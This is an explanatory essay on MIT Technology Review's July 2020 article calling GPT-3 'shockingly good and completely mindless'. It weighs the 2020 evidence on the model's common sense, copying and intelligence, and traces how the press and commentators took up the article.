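# "Shockingly good and completely mindless": MIT Technology Review on GPT-3, July 2020

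## What did the article say about GPT-3, and on what grounds?

On 20 July 2020 the magazine MIT Technology Review published *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, an article of roughly 700 words by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven. GPT-3 was a new language model from OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, and people with early access to it had spent the previous days posting many samples of its output on Twitter. Heaven called the model a huge leap forward but said it had no real intelligence.

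He has a PhD in computer science from Imperial College London, according to MIT Technology Review, and a master's degree in philosophy from University College London, according to the festival SXSW London. He is the magazine's senior editor for AI and probably was when he wrote the piece, since *Our mission*, an MIT Technology Review staff list from the pandemic period, gives him the same title.

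### What GPT-3 was

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a stretch of text. After each prediction, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can write by repeatedly picking a likely next piece and adding it to the text. The text that a user supplies at the start is the prompt. OpenAI (2020) described its service as "text in, text out", with the model attempting to match whatever pattern the prompt set.

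GPT-3 differed from its predecessor, GPT-2, mostly in size. It had 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion, and learned from 570 gigabytes of text, up from 40. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion among specialists, describes the two models as functionally similar. The discussion's participants found it remarkable that new abilities had come from scale alone.

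The ability that drew most attention was few-shot learning, which means doing a new task from a few examples placed in the prompt. Previously, developers who wanted a language model to do a particular task well usually had to collect thousands of labelled examples and train the model further on them. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model examples without changing its parameters. For translation, they might type several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, then one more English sentence, and let the model continue. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last figure was the best result at the time among systems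 that answered without looking anything up, including those trained specially for the task.

Few-shot learning helps to explain why so many demonstrations appeared so fast in July, since the people making them didn't have to train anything. Heaven did not mention few-shot learning, though he wrote of the model's "striking versatility".

### The demonstrations of July 2020

OpenAI released the paper in late May and opened a private beta, an invitation-only trial over the internet, on 11 June. Heaven wrote that the company had begun letting selected people in "last week", which is wrong by more than a month. The software engineer Kevin Lacker was already tweeting the results of his own test on 6 July, according to dated tweets collected at AIhub. Heaven may have meant a later widening of access. Dynamically Typed's July newsletter, *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web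 by storm*, reported that OpenAI had started inviting people from its waiting list "over the past few weeks".

Heaven opened with one of those people, Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist in San Francisco who had tweeted that playing with GPT-3 felt "like seeing the future". Sabeti's blog post, *GPT-3*, contains a Harry Potter screenplay in the style of Raymond Chandler, a press release in which President Kanye West moves the US capital to Disneyland, and a user manual for a flux capacitor. In most cases Sabeti had supplied a title and a line of description. He wrote that in about two thirds of the examples he had picked the best of several tries. Heaven left that out, but it matters to the "shockingly good" half of his headline because readers were seeing a selection of GPT-3's output.

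The artist Mario Klingemann used GPT-3 to write a comic essay about Twitter in the style of the Victorian humorist Jerome K. Jerome. He gave the model the title, the author's name and the first word, "It". In the essay, the narrator goes on holiday to the seaside and finds the whole place "twittering like a starling-cage". GPT-3 could also produce computer code. Sharif Shameem, a web developer, used it to build a tool that turned requests such as "a button that looks like a watermelon" into working page layouts. Heaven wrote that Shameem had done this by "tweaking GPT-3", but by Shameem's own account in the tweets at AIhub, he had written two samples in the prompt and the model had followed the pattern, which is few-shot learning. John Carmack, who pioneered 3D graphics in games such as *Doom*, wrote that the discovery that GPT-3 could more or less write code gave him "a slight shiver".

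Heaven described no experiment of his own with GPT-3. Few outsiders had access to it, and Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* reported that Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, had repeatedly asked for access and not received it. People without access, both admirers and doubters, were mostly judging the model from what users chose to post.

### The argument

The first fault Heaven raised after the demonstrations was that GPT-3 was "still prone to spewing hateful sexist and racist language". The charge was easy to support. On 18 July Jerome Pesenti, head of AI at Facebook, had posted offensive tweets that a GPT-3 application produced from single words such as "Jews" and "women". Brown and colleagues had themselves written in May that the model kept the biases of its training data. But hateful output is little evidence of whether a system has a mind, since bigoted people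 have minds.

Heaven argued in two short paragraphs that GPT-3's human-like output came from "excellent engineering, not genuine smarts", and gave two reasons. The model made "ridiculous howlers" that showed "a total lack of common sense" (everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes). Even its successes lacked depth, "reading more like cut-and-paste jobs than original compositions".

Heaven did not describe any specific howlers, though examples were available. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker had got the model to answer that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. A reader of Heaven's prose alone has to take the failures on trust, and cannot tell whether they were frequent or whether somebody had searched for them. "Total" is also a strong word to base on howlers, because a wrong answer about toasters shows that something is missing, but how much is missing depends on all the other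 answers.

The cut-and-paste charge led Heaven to explain how GPT-3 works. He correctly conceded that exactly what goes on inside it "isn't clear"; Brown and colleagues wrote that its decisions were "not easily interpretable". He then suggested that the model seemed to be good at synthesising text from the internet, which made it "a kind of vast, eclectic scrapbook" of millions of snippets that it glued together on demand.

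This description of how GPT-3 works is loose. GPT-3 computes each next fragment from its parameters rather than looking up passages and pasting them, although those parameters can in effect store passages, which the model can then reproduce. The description also fits poorly with Heaven's best example. Jerome died in 1927, so GPT-3 had no essay of his about Twitter to cut from. If we say that the model took the manner from Jerome and the subject from the web, then "snippets" means something like habits of style, and plenty of human parodists work that way too.

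Heaven added that he did not want to downplay OpenAI's achievement. He expected good uses, such as better chatbots and help with programming, and bad ones, such as misinformation bots and cheating on homework. He also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had tweeted that the GPT-3 hype was "way too much", and that the model had "serious weaknesses" and sometimes made "very silly mistakes". Because Altman was selling the product, his tweet is good evidence that the mistakes were real. It is not evidence that GPT-3 was mindless, and it ends by calling the model "a very early glimpse" of an AI that would change the world. The newsletter writer deliprao, in *GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype*, recalled that many researchers were also trying to contain expectations by putting "GPT-3" and "hype" in the same tweet.

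At the end of the article, Heaven wrote that "we have a low bar when it comes to spotting intelligence" and that if something looks smart, we easily fool ourselves that it is. He had in mind people like Sabeti, who wrote in a post the article mentions that "full AGI might not be too far away". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do the full range of human mental work. Heaven's point is a fair reason to discount their amazement, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. People who see intelligence too easily will report it whether or not it is there, so other evidence is needed to decide whether GPT-3 was intelligent. The article's final sentence, that GPT-3 is "still a tool made by humans", doesn't settle the question either, unless one assumes that nothing made by humans could be intelligent.

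Heaven quotes no independent researchers in the article's prose, but the original very likely included tweets from some. *OpenAI’s GPT-3*, a repost dated 23 August 2020, has tweets between the paragraphs, and the dated ones all come from the week before the original article was published and match the text around them. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, voiced a "suspicion" that GPT-3 used many of its parameters to memorise bits of text that don't generalise easily. Denny Britz, another researcher, recommended an evaluation with "embarrassing failure cases" and concluded that the field was closer to building "big compressed knowledge bases" than to systems that reason. Julian Togelius, also an AI researcher, compared the model to a clever student who hasn't done the reading and is bluffing through an exam. These informed opinions supply some of the support missing from Heaven's prose, though they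 are only tweets.

### "Mindless" in the headline and in the body

The article uses the word "mindless" only in its headline. The summary line below it adds the forecast that GPT-3 "won't bring us closer to true intelligence", which the body doesn't repeat either. Editors often write both lines, so the wording may not be Heaven's. The magazine's Spanish edition ran the piece under a different title, which says GPT-3 "sigue siendo estúpida" ("is still stupid"; MIT Technology Review lists Heaven as the author). "Stupid" is a different criticism from "mindless" and in some ways a milder one, since people ordinarily call something stupid only if it has a mind.

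The headline's wording is considerably stronger than the body's. The headline has "completely mindless", while in the body Heaven used "seems" and "isn't clear" when writing about the inside of the model. Someone who read only the headline would think the article had established what GPT-3 is, but the body contains observations about its output and a tentative metaphor.

"Mindless" can also mean at least three things, and the article supports them very unequally.

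"Mindless" can mean that GPT-3 had no common sense. Heaven said this explicitly, and GPT-3's glaring mistakes would have supported this meaning if he had listed them.

"Mindless" can mean that GPT-3 did not understand what words refer to or what follows from them. The article does not use the word "understanding", but "not genuine smarts" and the scrapbook passage suggest this meaning, since a scrapbook can be full of sentences without understanding any of them. Most readers probably took the headline this way. The claim needs more argument than Heaven gave it, because a system may understand some things and still make mistakes about toasters, as children do. A system might also conceivably avoid all such mistakes by relying on stored text.

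"Mindless" can also mean that GPT-3 had no consciousness or experiences. Heaven didn't address this. He wrote about errors, originality and hype, none of which bears directly on whether the model had experiences. The headline is therefore the only basis for citing the article as a verdict on machine consciousness.

### Four claims to test

Stripped of its jokes and its examples, the article comes down to four claims.

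1. **GPT-3 lacks common sense.** Heaven stated this outright. Anyone with access could test it by asking about everyday objects and events. The strong version, a "total lack", fails if the model gets a good share of such questions right without having seen the answers; the weaker version, that it lapses in ways a person would not, is easier to defend.

2. **GPT-3 recombines found text.** Taken strictly, this means that its output consists of copied passages, and a comparison with the training text can confirm or refute it. Taken loosely, it means only that everything the model writes derives from what it was fed, which nobody disputed.

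3. **GPT-3 brings true intelligence no closer.** This comes from the standfirst alone. The body has reasons for thinking that GPT-3 was not intelligent, which is a separate matter from whether it was a step on the way. The claim is a forecast, and it depends on what researchers later built by the same method.

4. **People see intelligence too readily.** This is a claim about readers, and evidence for it has to come from how people judge what machines write. Brown and colleagues had already found that human evaluators had difficulty telling GPT-3's short news articles from human ones. But failing to spot a machine's prose is one thing, and crediting a known machine with a mind is another; Heaven's complaint was about the second.

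## Did the evidence of 2020 show that GPT-3 was mindless?

In 2020 people could judge GPT-3 only by its answers and a general knowledge of how OpenAI had trained it. Its answers varied a great deal depending on who asked and how, so most of the dispute was about what a wrong answer proves.

### Common sense

Kevin Lacker's test produced the answer that a pencil is heavier than a toaster, but the rest of the test is weaker evidence that GPT-3 was mindless. Lacker used the question-and-answer prompt that OpenAI suggested, which contained five factual questions with correct answers, and then added his own questions. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, GPT-3 answers that a giraffe has two eyes and a frog has four legs, and it gives hunger or heat as possible reasons for a dog's bad mood. Lacker wrote that ten years earlier he would have thought a conversation partner like this was human.

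GPT-3 correctly answered four of five questions about which of two things is heavier. Someone tossing a coin would get at least four right about 19% of the time, so the score shows very little either way. Brown and colleagues had already run GPT-3 on larger tests. One was COPA, which asks which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. With 32 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 92.0%, compared with 50% for guessing and 94.8% for the best specially trained system. That result is hard to reconcile with Heaven's claim of a "total lack of common sense". But on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

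Lacker then asked GPT-3 nonsense questions. It answered that there are "three bonks in a quoit", that his foot has two eyes and that the sun has one. When he asked whether it understood these questions, it replied that it did. It also failed to keep track of simple events. When asked what was left in a box after two shoes and a pencil had gone in and one shoe had come out, it mentioned the remaining shoe but not the pencil.

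The usual reply to the nonsense answers is that GPT-3 continues whatever document the prompt seems to come from. Lacker's prompt looked like a quiz sheet on which every question has a confident answer, so the most likely next line was another confident answer, however silly the question. On this view, the nonsense answers reflect the kind of document the prompt resembled and don't settle whether GPT-3 could tell sense from nonsense.

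Nick Cammarata of OpenAI tested this by changing the prompt. He wrote in it that the AI answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then answered "yo be real" to the bonks question. Arram Sabeti, the developer whose tweet opens Heaven's article, was surprised and ran a longer trial, described in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. With six nonsense examples in the prompt, GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 new nonsense questions. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones, and most of those it rejected were questions nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Caesar.

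So Lacker's prompt was at least partly to blame, but GPT-3 also made mistakes in Sabeti's tests. It at first called "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense, apparently because both of the "how" questions in the prompt were nonsense. Sabeti had to add sensible "how" questions before GPT-3 answered it, and his tally counts that question as a success. When he rewrote his nonsense examples as sensible questions that kept some of the same words, GPT-3 wrongly rejected six of the eight, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" It seems to have relied on particular words as well as on meaning. Even with the improved prompt, it said that a bulldozer could fit inside a breadbox.

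### The Marcus and Davis tests

The most thorough attack of the year appeared in MIT Technology Review on 22 August. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote *GPT-3, Bloviator*, whose subtitle says that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". They still had no access to GPT-3, so a colleague who did, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. Most were short stories for GPT-3 to continue, covering biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning. In one, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. You sniff it but can't smell anything because you have a cold, and you drink it because you are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

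Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published the full list of 157 tests, of which they counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, said the tests covered about 80 distinct problems, almost all run at two settings. One setting made GPT-3 always choose the most probable next piece of text, and the other allowed some randomness.

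These figures don show that GPT-3 has common sense 45% of the time, because Marcus and Davis designed the problems to be hard. They first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out every problem that the game handled reasonably, without recording how many. They acknowledged, correctly, that their totals were "essentially meaningless". The magazine article prints six failures and no tally, so its readers had to open the full list to learn that successes were as common as failures.

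The selection also weakens their case, because one version of GPT-3 had already failed every problem on the list, and GPT-3 itself then got nearly half of the tests right. Some results also changed between the two settings. In one problem, the mother was in Barcelona and the father was in Tokyo. GPT-3 wrote that the child was born in Barcelona at one setting and in Tokyo at the other. A single failure is therefore poor evidence that the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

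Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer with early access, had made this objection before the tests existed. *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, includes his July tweet: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Branwen reported that when GPT-3 failed, he could nearly always find a prompt and settings that worked. Sabeti agreed that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work, and ran four slightly different story prompts five times each to show how much the quality varied. Marcus and Davis mostly ran each prompt once per setting. Repeating a prompt wouldn't have helped at the setting that removes chance from the output, because the model would have given the same wrong answer every time, even if the right answer was a close second.

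Marcus and Davis anticipated this objection. They reported that GPT-3 got the grape juice example right with a longer prompt, which explained that some mixtures were dangerous and others safe and then offered those two options. They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. They could have added that one correct choice between two options is weak evidence. Their reply is decisive for anyone who wanted to rely on GPT-3. It is a much weaker argument that the model knew nothing, since people can also know something and fail to recall it when a question is worded oddly.

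Branwen's principle, applied strictly, means that no failure could count against GPT-3. It also gives the model credit for some of the user's work, because someone who keeps changing the prompt until the right answer appears must already know it.

Marcus and Davis reran the grape juice story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the juice. With randomness turned off, GPT-3 put the drinker in hospital all three times, and they scored all three as successes. But if GPT-3 has the drinker hospitalized or killed whatever is in the glass, its answers are poor evidence that it knows about bleach or is ignorant about grape juice. Both answers probably come from how the story is set up. A narrator who mentions that you can't smell your drink is usually preparing the reader for poison, and many human readers would expect it too.

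Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had "only the dimmest sense" of what words mean and "no sense whatsoever" of how they relate to the world. Their tests support the claim that GPT-3 had a patchy sense of what words mean, which is close to their first conclusion, but they don't support the second. GPT-3 correctly worked out that if six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven. Marcus and Davis also wrote that GPT-2 had suffered from "exactly the same weaknesses", but a LessWrong post, *is gpt 3 capable of reasoning*, reports that GPT-3 did well on all the tested examples on which Marcus had faulted GPT-2. The prompt in that post introduced the speaker as Stephen Hawking, answering "clearly and correctly".

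### Cutting and pasting

If GPT-3 assembled its output from copied passages, it should have done badly on questions whose answers nobody had written down. Arithmetic is a convenient test because there are so many possible problems. Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems of each kind, put worked examples in the prompt and accepted only exact answers. GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions and 98.9% of two-digit subtractions right. With three digits, it got 80.2% of additions and 94.2% of subtractions right. Its scores fell to 25 to 26% with four digits and 9 to 10% with five.

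The two-digit result proves little, because there are only 10,000 such additions and a model of this size could have stored them all. There are a million three-digit additions. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit test problems, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 had got about 1,600 of the additions right, so copying from those two forms could explain about one correct answer in a hundred. When GPT-3 was wrong, it had often forgotten to carry a one. People make this mistake when they work out a sum, but a program that was looking up the answer would be unlikely to make it.

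This is good evidence that GPT-3 wasn't literally cutting and pasting, but the search would have missed sums set out in columns, in tables or in a sentence about prices. The fall from 80% to about 25% with one more digit is also suspicious, because a child who has really learned to carry can add four-digit numbers almost as well as three-digit ones. GPT-3 seems to have learned something more general than a list of sums but less general than the method taught in school. We also can't tell from its arithmetic how it wrote its comic essay about Twitter.

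Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on made-up words. They told it that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and asked for a sentence using the word. It wrote one beginning "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". It can't have copied the verb from its training data, though it may well have copied the structure of the sentence. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI, gave GPT-3 a task in "Roish", a language she had invented, and it picked up the rule. She then asked whether it had generalised or had only combined things it had already seen, and admitted that she had begun to doubt whether the two were easy to separate. If she is right, the loose version of the scrapbook charge, that GPT-3 only combines things it has already seen, is a weak criticism.

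A fair description in 2020 would have been that GPT-3 sometimes recited its training text but mostly composed new text. OpenAI had meant to remove its test questions from the training text, but a bug left some of them in. Brown and colleagues found 132 Winograd schemas (short puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to) in the training text, and GPT-3 did slightly worse on the questions that didn't overlap with it. Users who asked for new versions of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" tended to get chunks of the original.

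### A step towards intelligence, or up the wrong hill

According to the summary line of Heaven's article, GPT-3 was not a step towards true intelligence. Ten days later, the philosopher David Chalmers argued nearly the opposite in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a set of nine short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, writing that GPT-3 was "showing hints of general intelligence". Earlier AI systems had done well in single domains, such as one board game, but GPT-3 could converse, write simple programs, play chess and Go (not especially well), and pick up new tasks from a few examples.

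One of Chalmers's examples came from his student days in the laboratory of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, where people studied intelligence using letter puzzles such as "If abc goes to abd, what does iijjkk go to?" A fellow student, Melanie Mitchell, had spent years writing Copycat, a program that was good at them. In 2020 Mitchell gave such puzzles to GPT-3, and by Chalmers's account it did reasonably well, with answers such as iijjll, though not as well as Copycat. Chalmers used the example because nobody had built GPT-3 to do letter puzzles.

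Chalmers also used Heaven's word "mindless", but he applied it to GPT-3's training, which only analyses the statistics of language. He argued that a system needs some of the capacities of general intelligence to predict text really well, and that GPT-3 had therefore developed glimmers of them. He was fascinated by "a potential mindless path" to AGI. The headline doesn't distinguish the training process from its product, but an unintelligent process can produce something intelligent, as evolution did.

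His case is weak in two places. He measured intelligence by behaviour, as he said himself, and much of the behaviour on record came from demonstrations that enthusiasts had chosen to publish. He also relied on the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 when he asked what might follow with GPT-4, and two models are too few to establish much of a trend. The GPT-3 paper offered better support. Brown and colleagues compared eight sizes of the same model and found fairly smooth improvement on most tasks, with some sudden gains, as on two-digit sums, where the second-largest model got only about half right. These results made further progress by the same method a reasonable bet, but they couldn't show how far the method would go.

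The best argument on the other side came from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote before GPT-3 and presented at a conference in July. They define meaning as the relation between the forms of a language (its marks or sounds) and what speakers intend to communicate by them, and they claim that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

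They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at statistics and learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. This works for small talk. But one day the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

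The octopus example is persuasive partly because the octopus has so little to read. GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions of words, including many about bears, sticks and weapons, and it could have produced useful advice without any experience of bears. Bender and Koller could answer that GPT-3 would still have learned only form. But then their conclusion would depend largely on how they define meaning, and no performance by GPT-3 could count against it.

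Bender and Koller did make one testable claim. In an appendix, they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", found that it failed, and argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. By the time they presented the paper, GPT-3 had refuted that claim with a perfect score on two-digit addition. The result didn't resolve their deeper worry, which Chalmers shared, that GPT-3 never connected its words to perception or action. Chalmers called understanding "the big question", but he also thought that researchers might couple language models to other mechanisms to make up for such limits. If that worked, Bender and Koller could be right about GPT-3 and the summary line could still be wrong about where GPT-3 led.

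### Readers and the ELIZA effect

Heaven's remaining claim was that people see intelligence too readily. The closest thing to a measurement of this was an experiment in the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had models of various sizes write articles of about 200 words for them. A program picked the outputs, so no human could choose the best ones. For each model, about 80 people in the US saw a mixture of its articles and the real ones, and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine".

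People correctly judged whether an article was written by a human or a model 86% of the time when the model was deliberately bad, but only 52% of the time when it was GPT-3, where guessing gives 50%. A second experiment, with articles of around 500 words, also found 52%. Only 12% correctly identified the most convincing fake, an article about a split in the United Methodist Church.

The numbers are striking, but short news items are formulaic, and the readers could not know whether the quotations were real.

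Heaven was complaining about people who know they are dealing with a machine and still credit it with a mind. This is called the ELIZA effect, after a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions, and some users confided in it as if it understood them. Hofstadter later defined the effect as people's readiness to read far more understanding than is warranted into words that a computer strings together. But ELIZA had no facts to draw on. Lacker ended his post by imagining how it would have answered his question about who was president in 1801: "What answer would please you the most?" GPT-3 had correctly answered Thomas Jefferson, which the ELIZA effect can't explain because it concerns only how people feel about a machine.

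Selection made the impression stronger. Suppose one output in five is good enough to amaze people. Someone who generates five and posts the best will have an amazing one about two times in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), and someone who generates ten will have one nearly nine times in ten. Twitter users then select again by sharing the posts that amaze them. Askell, like Sabeti, said that she had picked an example, but that disclosure is easily lost when other people share the text. Critics selected in the other direction. Lacker looked for questions that would stump the model, and Marcus and Davis discarded the problems that AI Dungeon got right. People who followed the argument on social media in the summer of 2020 therefore saw mostly GPT-3's best and worst work.

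### What a careful reader could have concluded

By the end of 2020 it was clear that GPT-3 was unreliable in ways that no adult is, and that it was unwise to trust its unchecked output for anything important. But "completely mindless" was an overstatement. A system that gets 92% on COPA and most three-digit sums right has some grasp of what follows from what, even if that grasp is uneven and depends on the wording of the question. Whether GPT-3 grasped what its words refer to was still open, partly because people disagreed about what "refer" and "understand" should mean. There was no real evidence that it was conscious. Chalmers was open to the idea, mainly because he was open to the idea that a worm with 302 neurons is conscious. The forecast that GPT-3 brought true intelligence no closer was the least well supported claim, since the improvement with model size suggested the opposite and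 nobody yet knew where it would stop.

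## How did the article affect the press and the public debate?

Several writers used Heaven's article in the months after it appeared, but most took only a phrase or a fact from it and got their arguments elsewhere. Its influence is also hard to separate from that of other commentary, because many people were already describing GPT-3 as impressive and limited by 20 July.

### Who used the article

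The most prominent use was in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a set of essays by Annette Zimmermann and colleagues that the philosophy website Daily Nous published on 30 July. In the introduction, Zimmermann, the editor, wrote that GPT-3 "has been galvanizing public debate and controversy" and then quoted Heaven's headline in full, crediting the magazine. The introduction then contrasts people who think GPT-3 might be a step towards AGI with people who think such claims are overstated. It doesn't mention the howlers or scrapbook from Heaven's article. Zimmermann used the headline, which both praises and dismisses GPT-3, to show that there was a controversy.

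David Chalmers's essay, which comes straight after the introduction, calls GPT-3's training "mindless", though he may not have taken the word from the headline. Philosophers had long used it for processes such as evolution, and Chalmers may have finished writing before seeing the introduction.

Zimmermann's essay quotes more of the Arram Sabeti tweet about "seeing the future" that opened Heaven's article. After listing the things GPT-3 had written, the tweet ends, "It's shockingly good." So the magazine almost certainly took that half of its headline from Sabeti and added only "completely mindless" itself.

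Diggit Magazine's *How an 'essay writing robot' is echoing the voice of its creators* left out "completely mindless". It says people believe GPT-3 to be "shockingly good" and cites Heaven for it, so anyone who knew him only from this citation would take him for an enthusiast. The essay later argues something close to the omitted phrase, that GPT-3 "'knows' the arguments, but it does not 'understand' them", but there it refers to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI, rather than to Heaven.

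Freethink's *The most impressive language generator yet* credits MIT Technology Review only for the statement that GPT-3 was the most powerful language generator so far, and it relies on Kevin Lacker's test for the model's failings. It may have taken more from Heaven's article than it acknowledges. It introduces Sam Altman's tweet about hype in nearly the same way, with "even" Altman trying to "temper things a bit" where Heaven had him trying to "tone things down", and it also mentions, as Heaven did, that GPT-3 had written an article about itself. Since the writer had seen the magazine's coverage, it is reasonable to guess that Freethink borrowed Heaven's way of telling the story, but the piece does not repeat the claim that GPT-3's successes read like cut-and-paste jobs.

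Two blogs copied text from the article. Lifeboat reposted the headline and the opening paragraphs. The personal blog post *OpenAI's GPT-3* kept Heaven's ending, about how readily we see intelligence in things, and added that the Turing test "is not for AI to pass, but for humans to fail". That post is the clearest case of someone taking up Heaven's argument, but it is weak evidence that the article influenced the wider debate.

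### "Impressive, but" was already the usual line

In December 2020 Robert Dale, who writes about the language-technology industry, published *GPT-3*, a review of the model's commercial prospects, in a Cambridge University Press journal. It begins with eight headlines from that summer, and Heaven's is one of the four from the technology press. ZDNet's, from 1 June, was "OpenAI's gigantic GPT-3 hints at the limits of language models for AI". On 22 July *Wired* wrote that GPT-3 showed "how far the field has come – and how far it has to go", and on 30 July The Verge called the model "astonishingly powerful but still fighting its flaws". Dale thought these headlines accurately reflected the coverage, which acknowledged both how impressive the technology was and its limits.

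The general press sounded more alarmed. On 24 July the BBC asked "Have we seen our future?", and on 29 July the *New York Times* warned that machines were getting "terrifyingly good" at writing. But Dale added that the articles were usually calmer than their titles and reported GPT-3's limitations quite well. Heaven's headline was thus one of several that summer that were more dramatic than their articles.

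Dale didn't explain how he chose the eight headlines, and they don't divide as neatly as he suggested. He put *The Economist* with the general press, but its description of GPT-3 as "eerily human-like – for better and for worse" would fit just as well among the technology titles. Still, Heaven was not the first to combine praise with doubt, since ZDNet had raised doubts seven weeks earlier, before the demonstrations started.

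Of the technology headlines, only Heaven's denies that GPT-3 has a mind at all. The others mention limits, flaws and how far it still has to go, all of which could be true of a system with some intelligence. If the article had changed how people talked about GPT-3, one would expect its stronger claim to have spread, but there is little sign of that beyond direct quotations and reposts.

The idea behind Heaven's headline was already in circulation. Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta*, a newsletter item published the same day as Heaven's article, said that GPT-3 "excels at predicting text, not understanding it" and that there was no straight line from it to AGI. Tech Brew is very unlikely to have needed Heaven's article for this, since it drew on Lacker's test and on Altman's tweet from the day before. It also combined the two sides more carefully than Heaven's headline does,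 concluding that GPT-3 could be overhyped and "a step change in AI at the same time".

It is unclear whether BigDATAwire's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Generator Is Impressive* (2020), published on 21 July, drew on Heaven's article. It includes Mario Klingemann's Jerome K. Jerome essay, Sharif Shameem's layout tool and John Carmack's "slight shiver", all of which Heaven had used the day before. These were among the most popular GPT-3 tweets of the week, so two journalists could easily have picked them independently. A stronger sign of borrowing is that BigDATAwire follows its paragraph on bigoted output with the remark that GPT-2 had needed fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to deal with the same problem. Heaven had made that point in the same place, and it was not an obvious one to make. However, BigDATAwire does not credit the magazine, and it has material that Heaven lacked,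 including a poem in the style of Wallace Stevens and several of Lacker's nonsense questions.

### Sorting the hype

Journalists relied on similar sources partly because OpenAI decided who could try the model. Delip Rao, a newsletter writer, noted that the company itself said little in July. The people it had given early access posted demonstrations, which served as "billboards for GPT-3". Rao compared the arrangement to a nightclub's velvet rope, with people sharing screenshots partly to show that they had got in.

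To help readers decide whom to listen to, Rao sorted commentators by how much direct knowledge of the technology they had and whether they played it up or down. GPT-3's creators and the inventors who saw uses for it were knowledgeable and played it up. Rao considered them worth hearing, with allowance for cherry-picked demos. Investors and first-time users were also excited but knew less, so Rao heavily discounted their enthusiasm. Rao thought readers could ignore people who knew little and were dismissive.

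Rao took the knowledgeable doubters most seriously, though they were not always right. Some had become cautious after seeing earlier promises fail. Others were too attached to their own past work to notice a real change. Rao admitted making that mistake after a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. It took Rao a year or more to see what the result meant.

It isn't clear where Heaven belongs in this scheme. He had technical training but no evident experience with GPT-3, and he both played up and played down the model in the same article. Rao also warned about people at both extremes who co-opt any fashionable topic for attention, using words like "SHOCKING!". Heaven's headline is somewhat in this style, though most of the article is not.

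More seriously, the scheme could make Gary Marcus look like an uninformed cynic despite his decades of work on language and the mind, because using GPT-3 directly required an invitation from OpenAI, which had not let him in. Sorting people by what they know is a sensible way to save time, but it can't replace looking at their arguments. Rao also observed that on social networks, even playing something down adds to the buzz about it. The headline on Heaven's article was sceptical, but it included the words "shockingly good" and may well have sent some readers to look at the demonstrations.

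### The *Guardian*'s robot

Seven weeks after Heaven's article, the *Guardian* presented GPT-3 in almost the opposite way, in a comment piece published on 8 September under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020) reports that Amana Fontanella-Khan, opinion editor of the paper's US edition, worked on it with Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley. Porr had already got a GPT-3 blog post to the most-read spot on the website Hacker News to show that the model could fool people.

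The Guardian asked GPT-3 for about 500 words in simple language on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and supplied an introduction. According to The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020), the introduction began "I am not a human. I am Artificial Intelligence." The robot addressing humans in the headline was therefore a character that people had written into the prompt, and GPT-3 would have continued just as readily in the voice of a different character.

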